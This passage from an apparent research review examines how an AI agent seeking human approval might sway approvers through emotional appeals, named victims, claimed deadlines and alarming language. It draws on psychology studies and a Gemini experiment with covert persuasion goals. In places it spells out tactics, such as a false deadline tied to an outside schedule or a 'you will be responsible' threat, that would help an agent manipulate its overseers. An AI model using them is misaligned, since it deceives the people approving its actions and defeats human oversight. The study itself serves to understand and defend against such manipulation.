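Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the draft's "Absolute Constraints", which take priority over what operators and users want, include rules on large-scale manipulation. One overwrought request to one clinic would hardly be large-scale, but similar requests from every customer's agents might be. The draft also requires a model to fail a task if finishing it would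 break a rule. This would apply to an agent that could get approval only by manipulation. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that Microsoft asked for public comment on how its AI should interact with people in a sensitive state, and planned to train models on the code only after the consultation.

### Harm and the EU AI Act

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to reason and decide. It does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. If waiting for the backup really meant losing 25 hours, an irrelevant story about Mia could lead the approver to the right answer, which would be process harm without outcome harm.

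The researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose safety framework has an experimental threshold for manipulation. A single overwrought request falls far below this threshold, which King (2026) describes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* as covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploit certain vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived. Ten wasted staff hours at a clinic would almost certainly not count as significant harm, so Article 5 would not cover the Mia request, and probably not the false deadline either. If a hospital's agent used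 similar wording to get a nurse to skip a drug-dose check, a patient could suffer significant harm. The case might then depend on whether a true but overly emotional story counts as a purposefully manipulative technique.

Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure harms below the Act's threshold. Ethics rules prevent them from seriously harming participants, and they also argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. For example, an agent that wasted ten hours at each of 1,000 clinics would waste 10,000 hours in total, but no single approval would be serious enough to attract a regulator's attention.

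## Experiments on identified victims and vivid detail

Charity appeals commonly give a victim's name, age and illness, and psychologists have mostly tested the effect of these details in that setting. In 1987, the public sent more than $700,000 for the rescue of Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen down a well in Texas. That money could have paid for preventive care for many other children. Early experiments, most of them small, suggested that people reliably give more to an identified victim, but much larger ones have since found little or no difference. Graphic photographs have produced stronger effects in mock trials, though not consistently.

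### Donations to identified victims

A name usually reveals other details about a person, such as their sex, and a donor may be responding to those instead. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the victim. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs by drawing a card. Those who kept their tokens could share them with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share, and others drew it just afterwards. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

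Similar proportions of each group gave something (85% and 81%), so the number affected how much students gave but hardly affected whether they did. The second experiment is more relevant because an approver can only say yes or no. In Pittsburgh, 234 people who had just earned $5 for a survey read a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four families and said that the charity either had already chosen one of them for a new house or would choose one later. Of those told the charity had already chosen, 70% gave something, compared with 57% of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant.

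Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added personal details step by step. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless the public paid for an expensive drug. The students stated how much they would give, in shekels:

| What the students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
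| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Details seemed to increase gifts only for the single child, and those gifts were significantly larger than gifts for the unidentified child only when the students saw a photograph. In a second experiment, students who saw one identified child reported more distress than students in any other group, which suggested that emotion explained the larger gifts.

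The same researchers used real money in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). Of the students who read about one identified child, 90% gave something, compared with 61% for one unidentified child and 58% for eight identified children. When 62 students saw a single child and a group of seven side by side and could give to only one or the other, 43 chose the group, although about a third of the 62 gave nothing. People seem to prefer one child to several only when they don't have to compare them.

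Another of their experiments replaced the sick children with gifted children who needed money for a special course. Identifying a single child by name and face raised the amount students said they would give, but only when the child's family was poor. This result is shaky because the stated amounts varied enormously.

"Compassion fade" is the decline in concern as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims reduced helping. This effect is separate from that of identifying a victim, and an agent could exploit it without naming anyone, by writing about "a patient" when an outage affects forty patients.

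### Warning people about the effect

Telling donors that a single child can draw more money than the facts justify might correct the bias. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested this on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania who had just earned $5. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read that she faced hunger. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example.

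The lesson halved gifts to Rokia and left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged. Another experiment, with 165 people, had a similar result without any lesson. Before reading the appeal, participants either did some arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby". The average gifts in the two experiments were:

| Before the appeal | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
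| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson might have worked by implying that people give too much to victims like Rokia. To check, the researchers gave 99 more people a lesson that described people either as giving more to identified victims or as giving less to statistical ones. The wording had no detectable effect.

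The result is discouraging for charities, because the lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous. A similar effect would be close to ideal in approval requests. A warning that stopped approvers from being swayed by an irrelevant child, without changing how they responded to plain requests, would prevent mistaken approvals with little downside. But if the child's danger were real and depended on the decision, the same warning might lead the approver to discount it.

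It is unclear how the lesson worked. Participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the groups. Gifts correlated most strongly with these ratings among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). People who had the lesson may have felt just as much but relied on the feeling less, as the affect-as-information theory would predict. But each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance.

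Another experiment, with 159 people, is the closest to a real approval request. When Rokia's story appeared alone, people gave $2.38. When the statistics appeared with it, they gave $1.43, not significantly more than the $1.14 given after the statistics alone. The loaded request in the clinic example also puts figures next to Mia's story, so the figures might weaken the story's effect. But the charity's statistics were about other people in need, whereas the clinic's figures give the cost of approving the request.

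### Replications and meta-analyses

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from experiments that compared identified with unidentified victims. The average correlation was 0.05, equivalent to a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.10 when the identified victim was a single person and −0.09 when there were several. Results varied a good deal between experiments.

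Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed these data with a method that corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. They found moderate evidence of it and estimated the average correlation at 0.002, with strong evidence that the true average was zero. Lee and Feeley had seen little sign of bias in their own check.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the general method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages the estimates of many statistical models. By default, models that fix the average effect at zero start with half the weight, and if the evidence is weak, they pull the estimate towards zero. In the critique's example, a true effect of 0.20 could shrink to 0.10 because the method's starting assumptions favour small effects, and then to 0.05 because of the averaging. The critique also points out that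 an average of zero can conceal real effects in opposite directions.

Only the point about opposite directions offers much support for the identifiable-victim effect. The largest experiment in Lee and Feeley's collection had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. The other two experiments with the most statistical power also found correlations close to zero, and none of these results depends on a Bayesian correction. The effect may still exist for some victims and some donors, which is consistent with the different averages Lee and Feeley found for one victim and for several.

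FORRT lists one replication of the classic experiments in *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues, and records it as a failure. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.3%. The claim that a lesson about identified victims reduces the effect therefore also lacks independent support, because the replication found no effect to reduce.

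FORRT's entry on *The "identified victim" effect* also lists one failed replication, in which Majumder and co-authors repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. They tested 2,003 American online workers and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs, and imagined giving up to $5 of their earnings. Neither identification nor the number of children made a detectable difference to donations, distress or sympathy. Donations therefore did not reflect how many children needed help, but the study also found no special preference for a single child.

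Defenders of the original finding can point to several changes. Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum, whereas the Americans could offer at most $5. The Americans offered about $3 on average, and around 36% of those who read about children identified as American offered the maximum, so there was less room for a difference to appear. The researchers also blurred the photographs slightly and replaced the Israeli names with American ones.

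The use of hypothetical donations is a weaker defence of the original result, because the original experiment used them too. The $5 scale was also fine enough to detect a difference, since in some versions the children were Russian and participants offered less for them than for unidentified children. Identifying a victim can therefore reduce help if it marks the person as an outsider. The replication did not test Kogut and Ritov's real-money experiments.

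### Vivid detail

Researchers can vary how vivid a story is without changing the victim's identity or the basic facts. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of vividness and found little evidence that vivid information influences judgements more than dull versions of the same information. In 1988 Collins and co-authors suggested why people believe in the effect anyway. Their participants expected colourful messages to persuade other people, but these messages changed the participants' own opinions no more than plain ones did. Finding a loaded approval request "obviously persuasive" is therefore poor evidence that it would persuade an approver.

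Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered vividness as one of four possible causes of the effect. Small and Loewenstein report that vividness received only weak support, as did the certainty that an identified person will suffer and whether the harm has already begun. The best-supported cause was the share of the endangered group that people could save. For example, Jessica McClure was the only child in the well, so rescuing her saved everyone at risk. An agent could use the same effect without emotional language by writing that a restart would help "every patient now waiting" instead of giving the number.

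Kogut and Ritov defend vividness by pointing out that participants in the 1997 study each considered several victims, and that in their own experiments personal details had little effect when students read about a group. They also cite an experiment in which people who read a vivid, concrete newspaper report of a car accident thought their own risk of an accident was higher than readers of a dull report with the same information did. Approvers also have to judge risk, so vividness could matter in approval decisions even if it has little effect on generosity.

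The most useful recent evidence comes from *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), which reports a series of experiments that added a child's photograph, and in some versions a description, to an appeal. The additions made people feel more emotion but did not make them more willing to donate. One experiment compared an account of a hospital's work with a personal letter from parents to their child, who had died of cancer. The letter produced more emotion but less willingness to donate.

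So an approver might find a request moving and still make the same decision they would have made otherwise, or even become less willing to approve. Researchers who asked approvers only how they felt would miss this.

### Graphic evidence in mock trials

A mock juror's task seems closer to an approver's than a donor's task is, because jurors read a case, apply a standard and return a verdict about someone else. Courts also have to decide whether a horrifying photograph gives jurors useful information or only stirs their emotions, much as a designer has to decide what to include in an approval request.

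In *How a Classic Psychological Study Contributed*, True (2026) credits Douglas and co-authors with the first robust evidence that gruesome photographs increase guilty verdicts. In their 1997 experiment, 120 people read a detailed transcript of a murder trial, and some also saw colour or black-and-white photographs of a real murder victim. People who saw either kind of photograph were about twice as likely to vote guilty as those who saw none, a far larger effect than any of Lee and Feeley's averages. However, the sample was small, and a later experiment found a narrower effect.

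CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises an online experiment that the psychologist Jessica Salerno ran with 193 adults. Everyone read a description of the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs. Gruesome photographs raised convictions when they were in colour but not when they were in black and white, and Salerno attributes the difference to disgust. Because everyone had read the description, the colour photographs had an effect beyond that of the words.

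Pictures may also matter more when a case is already strong. True describes an experiment by Whalen and Blanchard in which 144 women read about a boy injured while trespassing in an abandoned building. Those who saw colour photographs of his injuries were more likely to award large damages, particularly when the injuries were severe and the owner was mainly to blame. If approvers react similarly, emotional material will influence them most when the plain facts already make approval look reasonable.

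Responses also depend on the victim's identity. *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* (2023) found that photographs of a murdered woman's body raised White participants' guilty verdicts when she was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. The increase came through emotions such as anger at the offender. Together with the lower offers for Russian children, this suggests that the same plea could sway some approvers but not others. Approvers could also make worse decisions about some groups of patients than about others.

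Verbal pleas have influenced decisions less consistently than photographs. Many courts let victims or their families describe how a crime has affected them in victim impact statements. Kahhale (2025) notes that these statements influenced death-penalty decisions in some mock trials and had no effect in others. An agent's account of a suffering patient is more like a victim impact statement than an autopsy photograph, so there is much less reason to be confident that it would sway a person deciding whether to approve a request than the results for photographs alone would suggest.

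### From donations and verdicts to permission

The results that look strongest mostly involve pictures. Kogut and Ritov found a significant increase for the single child only with a photograph, and Lee and Feeley's average effect was 0.07 for experiments that used a photograph and 0.01 for those that relied on names and ages. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the trial evidence. Approval requests are usually text. An agent that could attach an image of a patient would be a different case, and a cautious designer could disallow such images.

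Another difference between donating and approving is that donors give up their own money, so sympathy has to overcome some self-interest. Approvers usually lose nothing when they approve a request, and any loss may fall much later on an employer or a patient. That might make approvers easier to sway than donors. On the other hand, approvers are responsible for the system and may see dozens of requests in a week, while most donors in these experiments read one appeal.

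Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give a stranger in need, so their results can show that people gave inconsistently but not which gifts were too large. Permission decisions, however, often do have a better answer. In the clinic example, approving the request is a mistake whatever the approver feels. The donation experiments cannot show how often emotion causes that kind of mistake, because no donation in them could be judged right or wrong.

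Doctors' decisions are a closer comparison, because doctors also authorise actions that carry risks for other people. In 1990 Redelmeier and Tversky reported that doctors were more likely to order an extra test for an individual patient than for a group of similar patients. The individual was identified only by initials. Kogut and Ritov acknowledge that DeKay and co-authors later failed to replicate the result in two papers, and suggest that initials gave too little information to identify anyone. That is possible, but the failed replications are still a reason not to assume that professionals respond to a single patient in this way.

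In the signal detection model, if naming a patient lowered the approver's threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation, Lee and Feeley's average effect for donations, mistaken approvals would rise from 23% of unworthy requests to 26%. With Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate, the rise would be about a tenth of a percentage point. The earlier illustration assumed a shift five times as large as Lee and Feeley's average. Applying an effect from charity research to approvals is crude, but it suggests that naming a victim in an otherwise complete written request would change few answers. But even three extra mistakes in every hundred unworthy requests could matter if agents send thousands of them and some of the actions are irreversible.

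## Experiments on time pressure, claimed deadlines and alarming language

An agent can hurry or frighten an approver without naming any victim. Some deadlines are real, as when a request arrives at 17:58 for a decision due at 18:00. Others are only claimed. A request that arrives at noon may read "I need your approval in the next two minutes" when the approver has all afternoon and doesn't realise it. A heading such as "CRITICAL: total collapse is imminent" can frighten the approver without giving a deadline. Psychologists have tested real time limits mostly with gambles and, more recently, with advice from AI. The evidence on claimed deadlines comes largely from phishing and sales, and the evidence on alarming language largely from health campaigns.

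### Less time to decide

People in a hurry use less of the information in front of them. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which the stress of a time limit narrowed people's attention and reduced their working memory.

Time pressure can also change how people combine the information they use. Ordóñez and Benson (1997), in *Decisions under Time Pressure*, asked people to judge gambles that paid an amount of money with some probability and otherwise nothing. According to the theory they were testing, people multiply the probability by the amount when they state the most they would pay for a gamble, but add the two when they rate how attractive it is. Under a time limit, some people's attractiveness ratings fitted multiplication instead, but only in certain conditions.

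The clinic's decision requires multiplying the chance of loss by the hours at stake, because a 5% chance matters far more with 400 hours at stake than with four. An approver who adds would give the 5% the same weight in both cases. A time limit could therefore move some approvers from adding to multiplying, whereas the hurried students in Finucane and colleagues' experiment seemed to rely more on a single feeling. In either case, time pressure can change how a person decides as well as how carefully.

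Time pressure has no consistent effect on willingness to take risks either. *Tempus fugit* reports two experiments in which time pressure did not affect choices between possible gains but made people more cautious about possible losses. Both of the clinic's options are losses, so this result suggests that a hurried approver would be more likely to refuse the request and accept the certain loss of ten hours. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* summarises a meta-analysis of 213 results from 83 papers. Studies that compared a time limit with no limit found more risk-taking than studies that compared a tight limit with a looser one. The results of an experiment on approval requests might therefore depend on whether its unhurried group had no time limit or a looser one.

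Experiments with AI advice are closer to approval decisions, because an agent that asks to do something is usually also recommending it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's predictions at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown that restricted what the experts could do once it ran out.

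The researchers counted how often a wrong AI prediction led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, the level needed for a DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. In those cases, however, the hurried estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 for the unhurried ones. Across all the images, experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

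Because an approval is a yes-or-no decision, the 25% threshold is the better comparison, and the countdown made no difference at that threshold. But 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a modest effect. The experts had also judged every image themselves before they saw the AI's figure, whereas approvers rarely get to form their own judgment first.

Swaroop and colleagues tested the importance of judging first. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice straight away, others had to answer before seeing it, and a smaller group had no advice. In the main experiment, with 316 people, half of the participants also saw timers:

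| AI advice | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Average score (out of 1) | Faulty advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Shown at once | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Shown at once | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

"Faulty" advice here includes recommending the second-best medicine. People who saw the advice from the start followed it much more often when hurried, but their scores barely fell because the advice was usually good. Similarly, an approver who hurries through requests from a mostly reliable agent may do well on average while missing more of its mistakes.

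Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and co-authors in which people made an initial decision and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the AI less. Perhaps hurried people take the easiest option, copying the advice if they have no answer yet and keeping their own answer if they have one. If so, a hurried approver would tend to say yes if they saw only the agent's case for acting, but would be harder to persuade after forming a view.

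In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. After a shift with timers, people kept working quickly when the timers disappeared. So although a first hurried request may affect only one decision, an approver who has handled 99 of them may rush the next request even if it allows a whole day.

### Claims that time is short

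The timers in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments did not reduce the time available. Both groups in the main experiment had 20 minutes in total, and the 60 seconds per puzzle was only a recommendation. The timer turned red at zero and kept counting while people worked. Although it only implied urgency, it nearly halved the time people spent on a puzzle when they saw the advice immediately. However, participants also had other reasons to go faster, because they were trying to solve as many puzzles as they could and the best performer in each group received a $3 bonus.

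Phishing senders invent urgency, and recipients have good reason to ignore it. In *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, De Bona and Paci (2020) sent simulated phishing emails to 191 employees of an Italian company and found them more vulnerable to urgency than to an appeal to authority. The result does not show how either technique compares with a plain email.

*Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, a much larger study, reports that authority cues made people more likely to click, but does not include urgency in that headline result. The researchers rated nine simulated phishing emails for authority and urgency cues after an organisation's 62,000 employees had received them over six weeks. Despite the huge number of employees, there were only nine emails, so any other difference between the messages could be mistaken for the effect of a cue.

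Some people call urgency a warning sign when asked to explain their reactions to phishing messages. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) reports interviews with 25 people about phishing texts. Eight mentioned urgent wording, and two of them said it made them more likely to click, one because "I want to fix it right away". Most of the other six said it put them off. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails and explain which they found most and least convincing. Details that matched a worker's role and routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details raised suspicion. The workers knew every email was fake, which probably made them more suspicious than a busy employee would be. Still, a claimed deadline may also be more believable when it fits what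 the approver knows about the work.

*A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which emails that combined authority with scarcity (a hint that time or supply is running out) aroused the most suspicion, whether they were genuine or phishing. An agent requesting approval at a clinic might therefore make the approver suspicious by citing both the director and a deadline, even when both are real.

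Sales research can compare the same offer with and without a deadline. Hmurovic (2020), in *Temporally Designing the Consumer Experience*, ran 26 studies of online offers. In most of the studies, half of the shoppers saw a countdown timer. Prices ranged from about $5 for snacks to about $3,500. Of the 17 studies that measured how much people said they would pay, 15 found no effect, one found that the deadline raised the amount, and one found that it lowered the amount under some conditions.

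Older experiments with printed advertisements found more promising results, but often only for some offers or shoppers. Among those that Hmurovic reviews, Inman and co-authors found in 1997 that a deadline made people keener to buy at discounts of 20% or 50%, but at a 5% discount it either made no difference or made them less keen. In 2006, Howard and Kerin showed advertisements to customers of a furniture shop and found that a deadline made the offer more attractive only to people with little personal interest in the item.

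If approvers react in the same way, a deadline would make an action that already looks worthwhile more appealing but have little effect on one that looks pointless. It would also work best on approvers who are not paying close attention, which may well include someone answering a routine request at the end of a shift.

Hmurovic later published the research with Cait Lamberton and Kelly Goldsmith as *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*. They argue that a deadline reminds online shoppers that somebody is trying to persuade them. Ubal and Canayaz (2023) interviewed the three researchers for *The Decline of Limited-Time Offer Effectiveness* and report that a deadline could still help when the reason for it was outside the seller's control, such as a holiday or the customer's birthday.

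That exception matters for approval requests. "I need your approval in the next two minutes" gives no reason and might raise suspicion, but "Tomorrow's appointments open at 18:00" cites a clinic schedule that the agent apparently did not choose. If the 18:00 opening is false, the agent has told the approver the kind of lie that people seem most willing to believe.

According to Ubal and Canayaz, deadlines mainly increased actions that required almost nothing of the customer, such as opening an email or clicking an advertisement, rather than purchases. Approving a request also takes one click and requires nothing more of the approver at the time, so a claimed deadline might be more effective for approvals than for purchases. But approvers who take their responsibility seriously may consider a request as carefully as they would a purchase made with someone else's money.

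A claimed deadline will probably get a faster answer to a first request, but there is no good reason to expect many more approvals unless the deadline comes with a plausible outside cause. By the hundredth request, the approver has had plenty of practice at recognising the tactic. Shoppers seem to have learned to distrust countdowns across the internet, so some approvers may be sceptical of an agent's deadlines from the start.

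### Alarming language

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. In each sample, some people saw a frightening message and others saw a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This effect is modest but much larger than the average effect of identified victims.

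The average conceals a great deal of variation between samples, and two features of the message account for some of it. One is an efficacy statement, which tells readers that they are able to take the recommended action or that it will work. The other is whether people have to act only once, as with a vaccination, or repeatedly, as with exercise:

| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
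|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

An approval request has both features associated with larger effects. It calls for a one-time action, a single click, and it usually includes an explanation of how the action will solve the problem. Even the plain clinic request includes the words "a restart should fix it". If an agent adds a frightening description, the request becomes close to a typical fear appeal.

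In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). If this holds for approvers, changing "online booking is down" to "online booking is failing and patients are at risk" might have some effect, but adding capital letters and the word "catastrophe" might not increase it. The interval is too wide to be sure.

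Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages stressing only the seriousness of a danger had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages stressing both its seriousness and the reader's own risk did. The collapse of a booking system is serious for the clinic but may pose little risk to the person approving the restart. An agent could make the risk personal by writing "you will be responsible if this fails", which turns the report into a threat.

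The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. If alarming language lowered the approver's threshold by 0.29 standard deviations, the approver would mistakenly approve 32% of unworthy requests, up from 23%. If it lowered the threshold by 0.43, the figure would be 37%. The same calculation for naming a victim gave at most 26%.

These figures are probably too high for a well-designed approval request. Such a request should state the risks of approving, whereas the messages in most of the experiments recommended something sensible and gave readers little reason to refuse. The average also combines what people did with what they thought or planned, and attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but Lee and Feeley also found little sign of it in their collection of victim experiments. A stricter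 correction later reduced the average effect in those experiments almost to zero.

In nearly 80% of the samples, researchers measured people's responses on the same day as the message, and few samples involved a long series of warnings. The evidence therefore applies best to an agent's first alarming request. Research on alarms is more relevant to how people respond to the hundredth.

### False alarms and the true emergency

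If an agent keeps describing routine problems as emergencies, the approver may stop believing it and then refuse or delay a request that really is urgent. Alarm researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

The effect of false alarms is hard to measure outside the laboratory because people ignore warnings for many reasons. Residents who stay home during an evacuation mention the cost of travel, dangerous roads and the fear of looting, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The article describes a laboratory experiment on weather warnings in which the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn isolated the effect by controlling how many false alarms each participant had experienced.

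In another laboratory experiment, 138 students worked on a task while alarms went off that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, instead of responding to every alarm. If they could not tell genuine alarms from false ones, a student who responded to a quarter of the alarms would have missed about three-quarters of the genuine ones.

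Professionals can cope better with false alarms when they have other sources of information. In a study of air traffic control, 45% of the alerts that warned of a possible collision course were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more of them unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the problem developing. In laboratory experiments, too, false alarms did much less damage when people could check whether an alarm was valid, although the benefit depended on how busy they were.

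An approver who cannot check a claim of urgency can judge it only by the agent's record. Suppose, as in the clinic example, that approving an unnecessary restart wastes ten staff hours on average, and that the same restart would save 100 in a true emergency. If *q* is the chance that the claim is true, the approver should say yes when 100*q* is greater than 10(1 − *q*), which is when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. With these stakes, the approver should tolerate many false alarms, and giving up on the agent after two or three would be a mistake.

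Enough false alarms will still make refusal the right policy. Laplace's rule of succession can estimate *q* from experience by dividing the number of true claims so far plus one by the total number of claims plus two. Before any claims, the estimate is one half, so the approver should believe the agent. After ten false claims and no true ones, it is 1/12, and the approver should refuse the eleventh. After 99 false claims, it is 1/101, and the hundredth is worth approving only if a true emergency would save more than 1,000 hours. If that claim is true and approving it would save 100 hours, the approver will wrongly refuse it despite reasoning correctly from the agent's record.

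The calculation assumes that the approver finds out each time whether the emergency was real. People learn that a weather warning was wrong when the storm does not arrive, but an approver who authorises a restart may never discover that it could have waited. False claims that go undiscovered do not reduce the approver's trust in the agent, so its later warnings may be as persuasive as its first, unless the approver has stopped reading the requests.

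## Experiments in which an AI addresses people with emotional appeals

In the experiments on charity appeals, countdowns and health warnings, people wrote the messages in advance and everyone in a group saw the same one. A language model can answer objections and change its approach during a conversation, so its emotional appeals might work better than prewritten messages. They might also work worse, if people distrust emotional appeals from a machine.

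*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was better at changing attitudes on social and political issues. Most of the evidence suggests that emotional appeals add little to language models' persuasiveness.

### A hidden goal, with and without manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly by testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered one topic in public policy, finance or health. The policy topics included police use of live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

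Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues. The researchers class these cues as features of a message that bypass a person's reasoning, such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline. A second group's model also had a covert goal, but its instructions did not mention such cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the experiment compared persuasive conversation with persuasive reading.

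The researchers tracked eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency or scarcity, false promises, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (disparaging or unfairly blaming another group), attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make people doubt the people and institutions around them.

Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and made two decisions. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

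The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not, and a ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high as in the card group. A belief counted as stronger if it moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale that the model or cards supported, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to that side.

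| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | Goal and cues | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Stronger belief | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | Goal and cues | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Flipped belief | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Petition or adviser | Goal and cues | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| Petition or adviser | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
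| Money | Goal and cues | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| Money | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the result may reflect no difference from the cards.

The model had its largest effect in finance. Among people who already leaned toward the model's position or had no preference, 49% strengthened their view after talking to the model with cues, 42% after talking to the model with only a goal, and 17% after reading the cards. In health, the model with only a goal strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards were also more persuasive than the cards on other topics, possibly because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

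Comparing the two AI groups shows what manipulative cues add. The groups did not differ significantly on nine of the twelve outcomes, including all six decisions about what to do. On the other three outcomes, the model with cues did better: strengthening beliefs in finance, strengthening beliefs in health, and reversing beliefs in health.

Country made more difference, with participants in India differing significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to commit to an action, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Belief change measured in one country could therefore poorly predict what approvers in another will do.

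### Propensity and efficacy

A model's propensity for manipulation is how often it uses manipulative cues. Its efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. Developers can measure propensity from a model's messages alone, but they need human participants to measure efficacy.

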